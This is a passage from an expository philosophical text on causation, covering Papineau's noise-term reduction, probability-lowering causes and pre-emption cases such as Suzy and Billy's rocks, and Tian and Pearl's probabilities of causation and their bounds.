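A system can have independent noise terms and still get the direction of causation wrong. Suppose two coins are tossed, and let X be the number of heads on the first coin (0 or 1) and Y the total number of heads. Then Y = X + e, where e is the number of heads on the second coin and is independent of X. But X can also be written as a function of Y and independent noise. If Y is 0 or 2, X is certain, and if Y is 1, X is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so an imaginary third coin, independent of Y, can settle X whenever Y is 1. This reversed system fits the probabilities perfectly, although the total does not cause the result of the first toss. A reversed system can be constructed in the same way for any two correlated variables.

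Papineau discusses a narrower version of the problem, in which two quantities follow a joint normal distribution. He answers by requiring that a system be expandable, meaning that we can add any quantities correlated with those in it and still keep all the noise terms independent. The second coin is correlated with Y but not with X, so when we add it, Y becomes a collider and the reversed system fails. This works well for the coins, but Papineau only hypothesises that it works in every case. In his 2025 paper, he adds that some unwanted systems are not genuinely lawlike and that others mix large-scale quantities with microscopic ones. The reduction remains a conjecture until someone proves that such restrictions exclude every wrong system and no right ones.

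Chance raises a different difficulty. To count the radioactive source as a cause of the bell's ringing, Papineau adds a noise term that stands for how the chance event turns out. The ringing then follows from the source, the detector and this term. But the term records what happened, and nothing fixed it in advance. Adding such a term lets any chance event satisfy a "deterministic" law, so in these cases Papineau must rely mostly on the independence of the noise terms to tell cause from effect.

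### Why causes come first

Papineau's definition does not mention time, so he has to explain separately why causes precede their effects. This requires explaining why the independent noise terms always come before the quantities that depend on them. He suggests that the noise terms arise when quantum systems interact with large objects and settle into definite states. Different systems usually do this in unrelated ways, which would make the terms independent, and the definite state always comes after the indefinite one. Papineau admits that there is more to say. His suggestion also explains one asymmetry in time by another, although the second belongs to physics and not to the meaning of "cause".

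If he is right, the theory also explains Reichenbach's forks. Two effects of the same cause will normally be correlated, while two causes of the same effect need not be. A single event therefore tends to leave many correlated traces, but is not usually preceded by many correlated signs.

Papineau also has to show that every effect has an independent source of variation. This resembles the assumption made by some regularity theorists that every effect has at least two alternative causes. He defends it on physical grounds, since a freak quantum event could in principle disrupt any outcome. Critics have imagined a world containing only one hard ball that strikes another and moves it. This world has no noise terms, so on Papineau's theory the first ball does not cause the second to move. He replies that causation in such a world is conceivable but impossible, because he is describing what causation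 turns out to be, not what people mean by the word. Hume could not give this reply, because he wanted to know what people mean by it.

### The same independencies without a reduction

In *The Worldly Infrastructure of Causation*, Weinberger, Williams and Woodward start from many of the same facts, but they ask what the world must be like for people to succeed in finding causes, rather than trying to define causation. Part of the answer is that many things are independent of one another. If everything were correlated with everything else, there would be no colliders to find, and no coin toss could assign patients to treatments independently of their health. It also helps that people can often intervene on one thing without disturbing others, and that large objects usually behave the same way whatever their microscopic details.

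In a shorter essay, Weinberger, Williams and Woodward, in *Why Does Causal Reasoning Work?*, reject the idea that X causes Y whenever a law links them. The law for an ideal gas is an example:

pressure × volume = constant × temperature.

We cannot tell from the gas law alone which quantities are causes. If the gas is in a rigid box surrounded by a large bath of water, the box fixes the volume and the bath fixes the temperature, so together they determine the pressure. If we replace the lid with a weighted piston, the weight fixes the pressure, and the volume becomes the effect. The same law is therefore compatible with different causal directions. Papineau could agree, since his noise terms also add something to the law.

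Weinberger and colleagues give physical reasons why so many things are independent. Gravity and electromagnetic forces weaken with distance, most large objects are electrically neutral, and the Earth's gravity is much stronger than the pull of anything nearby. Collisions also destroy correlations. Two gas molecules have correlated momenta just after they collide, but later collisions with other molecules soon make them effectively independent. Weinberger and colleagues say that Papineau suggests no physical basis for independence, but this overlooks his proposal about quantum systems.

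They also describe methods that can find the direction between just two variables by using more than facts about independence. Some of these methods assume that the effect equals a function of the cause plus independent noise. For the coins, this holds from X to Y but not from Y to X, because the spread of X depends on Y. Such methods did well above chance when researchers tested them on pairs whose direction was already known, such as altitude and temperature. They cannot find the direction if, for example, the relation is a straight line and both variables are normally distributed, because the assumption then holds in both directions.

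The main disagreement is over whether causation consists in the independencies together with laws. Papineau thinks it does. Weinberger and colleagues are sceptical of any such reduction and claim only that people can use the independencies to discover causes. They also decline to say whether one ball causes the other to move in a world containing only those two balls, because people developed their causal concepts in a very different world.

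Woodward has argued elsewhere that correlations can reveal causal order only with further causal assumptions. Papineau replies that some larger set of possible correlations would always be enough, but the theorem he relies on does not guarantee that those correlations actually exist. If they are missing in some case, a reductionist must either base the direction of causation on something else, such as time order or the form of the laws, or accept that there is no fact about which event is the cause.

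## Single events and causes that lower the probability

Correlations involve many cases, but people also want to know the causes of single events. For example, most scientists think that a giant meteor killed the dinosaurs. On Hume's account, this requires that events like the dinosaurs' extinction always follow events like the meteor strike. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there seems to be no such regularity, because the next giant meteor cannot kill the dinosaurs again.

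A follower of Hume can choose broader kinds of event, such as "large meteor strike" and "mass extinction", but then the regularity may have exceptions. Adding the meteor's exact size, speed and landing place would remove the exceptions, but eventually only one event would fit the description. The regularity would then hold trivially, and the same method could make almost any earlier event nearby count as a cause.

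The probability-difference criterion has the same problem with single events if probabilities are frequencies, but not if they are chances, because a meteor can raise the chance of a single extinction. Even with chances, the criterion gives wrong answers about single events, because some causes lower the probability of their effects and some events raise the probability of an outcome without causing it.

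### Causes that lower the probability

In Deborah Rosen's example, a golfer's shot hits a branch near the green and bounces into the hole for a birdie, one stroke under par. Balls that hit branches rarely go in, so hitting the branch made a birdie less likely, even though the ball went in because of the bounce.

Salmon describes a game in which a player throws a four-sided die and then draws a card, winning a prize if the card is red. If the die lands on side 4, the player draws from a deck with 4 red cards and 12 black ones. Otherwise the player uses a better deck, in which three-quarters of the cards are red. The overall probability of winning is

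¾ × ¾ + ¼ × ¼ = 10/16.

Landing on side 4 reduces the probability of drawing a red card to ¼. If the player then draws a red card, drawing from the poor deck is part of the causal chain that led to the prize, although its ΔP is ¼ − ¾, or −½. Salmon stresses that such cases are common. In craps, for example, starting with a 4 lowers a player's probability of winning from just under ½ to ⅓, but the player can still win by throwing another 4 before a 7.

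Pre-emption provides a third example. Suzy and Billy want to break a bottle with a rock. Billy decides to throw only if Suzy doesn't, and there is a 10 per cent chance that he will fail to follow this plan. He hits the bottle 90 per cent of the time, and Suzy hits it 50 per cent of the time. Suzy throws, Billy does not, and her rock breaks the bottle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the probabilities:

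- if Suzy does not throw, 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81;
- if Suzy throws, 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.545.

Suzy's throw broke the bottle, but it made the bottle less likely to break, because it replaced Billy's throw with a worse one.

### Events that raise the probability without being causes

Now suppose that Suzy and Billy throw at the same time, and that Suzy hits the bottle while Billy misses. Billy's throw raised the probability that the bottle would break from 0.5 to 0.95, but it did not break the bottle. Jonathan Schaffer calls such an event a fizzler.

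In *Do All and Only Causes Raise the Probabilities of Effects?*, Hitchcock considers these cases harder to deal with than causes that lower the probability. One response is to deny that there is any further fact about which event was the cause. This is plausible for some chance events. Suppose two people each turn a light source by 30 degrees, which together raises a photon's chance of passing through a filter from 0 to 0.75. If the photon passes, it makes no sense to ask which person's turn was responsible, because both contributed to the chance and the rest was luck. Paul Humphreys takes the same view of a mouse that develops a tumour after exposure to two carcinogens. But this response does not work for the rocks, because something else happens after the throws: one rock hits the bottle and the other misses.

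### Describing the events differently

Rosen defends the probabilistic theory by describing the golf shot in more detail. Given the force of the shot and the exact angle at which the ball struck the branch, the ball may have been very likely to go in. This reply moves the theory towards Hume's, because in a deterministic world a sufficiently detailed description makes the effect certain, and the result is a constant conjunction.

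Salmon considers such descriptions ad hoc, since the topic is golf and not particle physics. This seems too harsh, because the angle does help to explain why the ball went in. His better objection is an invented example in which there are no further details to describe. An excited atom at energy level 4 drops to level 3 with probability ¾ or to level 2 with probability ¼. It then reaches level 1 with probability ¾ from level 3, but only ¼ from level 2. These are the same numbers as in the card game. If the atom goes from 4 to 2 to 1, its stay at level 2 is part of the causal chain, although it made the atom less likely to reach level 1.

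Describing the effect in more detail also helps with some fizzlers. In Hitchcock's example, Barney smokes, spends a lot of time in the sun and gets skin cancer. His smoking raised the probability that he would get cancer of some kind, but not that he would get *skin* cancer. This approach is less natural for the bottle. We would have to describe how it shattered in a way that made Billy's throw irrelevant, yet we can know that Suzy broke it without such a description.

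Hitchcock prefers to deal with the golf ball by specifying what the cause is compared with. In his version, a golfer slices her drive, and the ball bounces off a tree and into the hole. The slice made a hole-in-one more likely than if she had not swung at all, but less likely than if she had hit the ball squarely. On his view, the slice caused the hole-in-one relative to not swinging, but not relative to hitting the ball squarely. Salmon makes a similar point about the card game. A player sent to the poor deck could walk away, and compared with that, drawing a card raises the probability of winning from 0 to ¼.

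This is a good answer for golf and cards, but it does not help with Suzy, because if she doesn't throw, Billy probably will, whatever she does instead.

### Tracing the steps in between

I. J. Good proposed considering the events between cause and effect. In his example, Dr Watson sees that Moriarty is about to push a boulder onto Sherlock Holmes, and pushes it first, hoping to make it miss. The boulder kills Holmes anyway. Watson's decision lowered the probability of Holmes's death, but Good counts it as a cause because it led to the death through a chain of events, each of which strongly caused the next.

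Humphreys proved a theorem that limits this method. Suppose that C affects E only through D, so that D and not-D both screen off C from E. Then

P(E|C) = P(D|C) × P(E|D) + P(not-D|C) × P(E|not-D),

and the same equation holds with not-C in place of C. Subtracting one from the other gives

ΔP from C to E = (ΔP from C to D) × (ΔP from D to E).

If both links are positive, their product is also positive, so a simple chain of this kind cannot connect a cause to an effect that the cause makes less likely.

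David Lewis avoided this limit in 1986 by replacing conditional probabilities with counterfactuals. On his theory, E depends on C if both occur and E's chance would have been much lower without C. C causes E if a chain of such dependences leads from C to E. Let D be the presence of Suzy's rock in mid-air, after Billy has decided not to throw. D depends on Suzy's throw. The shattering depends on D, because if her rock had been absent at that moment, Billy would still have decided not to throw, and no rock would have been on its way to the bottle. By contrast, the conditional probability P(E|not-D) is high, because not-D mostly covers occasions when Suzy did not throw and Billy did.

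Lewis accepted that his theory failed for other kinds of pre-emption. Suppose that both children throw with perfect aim and Suzy's rock arrives just before Billy's. Then, at every stage of her rock's flight, the bottle would still have broken without it. Salmon's atom is also a problem for anyone who wants to add intermediate links, because nothing happens between one energy level and the next. Lewis's theory also counts Billy's simultaneous throw as a cause. Ned Hall suggested comparing the chances just before the effect, when Billy's rock is already certain to miss. This works unless the rock could still swerve at the last moment. Hitchcock objects that people know who broke the bottle without knowing whether the rock could swerve.

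Salmon himself proposes looking for a continuous physical process, such as the flight of the ball from the branch to the hole. This is close to Hume's requirement that a cause be next to its effect or connected to it by a chain of causes. Schaffer combines processes with probabilities by saying, roughly, that a cause raises the probability of the process that actually produces the effect. Suzy's throw counts as a cause because it raised the probability of the process that broke the bottle. Billy's throw raised the probability of a different process, which did not break it.

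Hitchcock has two objections to relying on processes. First, light and sound also travel from Billy to the bottle, so the theory needs a way to identify which processes matter, and that probably requires probabilities or counterfactuals again. Second, some causes have no relevant process connecting them to their effects. For example, a bodyguard who jumps in front of a bullet causes the target to survive by stopping a process. Salmon himself allows for exceptions in quantum mechanics, which may include his atom.

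### Holding the actual course of events fixed

Fenton-Glynn (2016), in *A Proposed Probabilistic Extension of the Halpern and Pearl Definition*, starts from the idea that a cause raises the probability of its effect when no back-up cause interferes. To test this, he compares interventions on the cause while holding some other variables at their actual values. These variables can include effects of the cause, which Cartwright's background contexts had to leave out.

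When Billy waits for Suzy, he does not in fact throw, so we hold that fixed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also assumes a 1 per cent chance that the bottle breaks without any throw, so that

- P(shatters|do(Suzy throws), do(Billy doesn't)) = 0.50;
- P(shatters|do(Suzy doesn't), do(Billy doesn't)) = 0.01.

Suzy's throw therefore counts as a cause.

When Suzy and Billy both throw, Billy's throw is a cause only if it raises the probability that the bottle shatters, even in combination with what happened to his rock afterwards. We hold fixed that Suzy threw and hit the bottle. If Billy throws and misses, the probability of shattering is 0.95. If he does not throw, it is 0.95 when we also hold his miss fixed, and 0.9505 when we do not (the encyclopedia's example includes a tiny chance that his rock hits the bottle even if he does not throw it). His throw does not raise the probability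 in either comparison, so it is not a cause.

This theory gives the right answer in both cases, but its answer depends on the choice of variables. If the model includes only variables for who threw and whether the bottle broke, Billy's throw raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.95 and counts as a cause. Like other theories based on interventions, it may also not be reductive, but Fenton-Glynn thinks it can still be illuminating.

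### Confining the criterion to general causation

Eells applies the probability account only to general causation. He has a separate theory of single events, based on how the effect's probability changes over time. The examples above don't count against the general claims, since Billy's miss, for instance, is no reason to doubt that throwing rocks at bottles breaks them.

Hitchcock objects to treating the two relations as independent, because whether one event caused another surely has a lot to do with the tendency of events of the first kind to cause events of the second. Eells could accept some connection between the relations and still deny that either defines the other. But limiting the criterion to general tendencies leaves questions about single events unanswered, including those that courts have to decide. If a drug raises the risk of a birth defect and a child has that defect, the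 court needs to know whether the drug caused the defect in this child.

### Probabilities of causation

Often the best that anyone can do is to estimate how likely it is that C made the difference. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, study three such probabilities:

- The **probability of necessity** is the probability that E would not have occurred without C, given that both occurred. In other words, it is the probability that the counterfactual clause Hume added to his definition is true of the case.
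- The **probability of sufficiency** is the probability that C would have produced E, given that neither occurred.
- The **probability of necessity and sufficiency** is the probability that E would occur with C and would not occur without it.

These are counterfactual, unlike the "sufficiency" and "necessity" that Comolatti and Hoel calculate from ordinary conditional probabilities.

To relate them to ΔP, suppose that each person's response to C is determined. Let k be the proportion of people who would get E only with C, v the proportion who would get it only without C, and u the proportion who would get it either way. The probability of necessity and sufficiency is k. If nothing confounds the comparison, people with and without C have the same mix of responses, so

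P(E|C) = k + u

P(E|not-C) = v + u

ΔP = k − v.

ΔP therefore equals k only if v is zero, meaning that C never prevents E. If there is confounding, the two groups contain different mixes of cases, and ΔP can equal k only by coincidence. When C never prevents E and there is no confounding, the probability of necessity is ΔP / P(E|C), and the probability of sufficiency is Cheng's causal power.

On these assumptions, the Australian figures give a probability of necessity of 0.13/0.14, or 93 per cent. If Jill is a typical smoker with lung cancer, she would probably have avoided it by not smoking. The probability of sufficiency is only 13 per cent, which is the causal power found earlier.

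The probability of necessity can be lower than the probability that C was a cause. Under the earlier regularity E ↔ (C & A) or D, C contributed in 300 of the 370 people who had C and got E, or 81 per cent. But 30 of those 300 also had D and would have got E anyway, so the probability of necessity is only 270/370, or 73 per cent. Pre-emption makes the gap larger. When Billy waits for Suzy, the bottle would have had only a 19 per cent chance of surviving if she had not thrown, yet she certainly broke it. Tian and Pearl agree that these measures are too crude for processes with several stages.

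Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, describe a bank that checks men's credit scores and rejects all women outright. Alice, who has bad credit, is rejected for a loan. She would still have been rejected if she had been a man with bad credit or a woman with good credit. Her credit played no part, however, since the bank never looked at it. Their method holds fixed that Alice did not fail a credit check, much as Fenton-Glynn holds Billy's decision fixed, and identifies her sex as the cause. It also gives causes a graded score by averaging over choices of what to hold fixed, but it requires a complete causal model of the case.

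### Bounds

Without the assumption that C never prevents E, the data determine only a range for each probability. If there is no confounding, k lies between ΔP (or zero, if ΔP is negative) and the smaller of P(E|C) and 1 − P(E|not-C). In the psychoanalysis example, half of the treated patients and half of the untreated ones recover, so treatment could be necessary and sufficient for recovery in anywhere from 0 to 50 per cent of patients.

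The lower limit for the probability of necessity is 1 − 1/RR, where RR is the risk ratio. Courts have often required a risk ratio above 2 before holding someone responsible for an illness. Without confounding, such a ratio guarantees that the exposure was more likely than not to be necessary for the illness. But a lower ratio does not show that the exposure was probably unnecessary, because the true probability of necessity may be above the limit.

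If there is confounding, observational data alone say nothing about the probability of necessity, which could be anything from 0 to 1. Adding an experiment can narrow the range to

[P(E) − P(E|do(not-C))] / P(C & E) ≤ probability of necessity ≤ [P(not-E|do(not-C)) − P(not-C & not-E)] / P(C & E),

with 0 and 1 as the outer limits. Tian and Pearl illustrate this with an invented lawsuit over a patient who died after choosing to take a drug:

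| | Deaths per 1,000 with the drug | Deaths per 1,000 without it |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial | 16 | 14 |
| Patients who chose for themselves | 2 | 28 |

The drug barely raised the death rate in the trial, as the manufacturer points out, and among patients who chose for themselves, ΔP is even negative, at −0.026. Yet the lower limit on the probability that the drug caused the patient's death is (0.015 − 0.014)/0.001, or 1, so the drug certainly killed the patient, if we ignore sampling error. The trial implies that among 2,000 patients, half of whom choose the drug, 28 would die if nobody took it. The 28 deaths among patients who avoided the drug account for all of these, so the two users who died would have survived without it.

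### Recent work

Tian and Pearl's formulas cover causes and effects with two values each. In *Identification of Probabilities of Causation*, Shu, Wang and Li (2025) derive bounds for any finite number of values. In an invented example with three treatments, between 50.9 and 58.8 per cent of patients would do well on the first, badly on the second and moderately on the third. An earlier method put the lower limit at 42.8 per cent, too low to show that most patients would respond this way. They prove that their bounds are always valid, but have checked that the bounds are the narrowest possible only for variables with three or four values.

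Information about other variables can also narrow the bounds. In the psychoanalysis example, 70 per cent of treated poor patients recover, compared with 50 per cent of untreated ones, so treatment makes the difference for at least 20 per cent of the poor. For the rich, the figures are 30 and 50 per cent, so it makes the difference for at most 30 per cent. Averaging over both groups narrows the range from 0–50 per cent to 10–40 per cent. *General Probabilities of Causation with Causal Knowledge* (Shu, Lei and Li, 2026) extends this approach to variables with more than two values. In the paper's invented diabetes study, knowing patients' family history lowers the upper bound for one pattern of responses from 55.1 to 3.3 per cent.

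All these calculations treat people's responses as determined, but the world may not be deterministic. Watson and Beckers (2026), in *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*, allow the outcome to depend on chance even after every hidden factor is fixed. Bounds derived without further assumptions stay the same. But the assumption that C never prevents E becomes implausible, because it requires that, for every setting of the hidden factors, E is either certain with C or impossible without C. Watson and Beckers replace it with the weaker assumption that C does not *lower the chance* of E under any setting. The old exact values are then only lower limits.

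The earlier probabilities of 0.37 with C and 0.10 without it illustrate the difference. If hidden factors determine who gets E, and C never prevents it, the probability of necessity is 73 per cent, as before. If instead everyone has the same two chances, a person who got E with C would have had a 90 per cent chance of avoiding it without C. On Watson and Beckers's weaker assumption, and without confounding, their formulas give a range of 73 to 96 per cent.

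Even a range this wide can sometimes settle a practical question. In one example, treatment raises the recovery rate from 21 to 49 per cent, and a doctor will use it only if it helps more than three patients for each one it harms. It must therefore harm fewer than 14 per cent of patients. The trial and observational data together allow up to 16 per cent, which leaves the doctor undecided. Adding the weaker assumption lowers the limit to 11.5 per cent, so the doctor will use the treatment.
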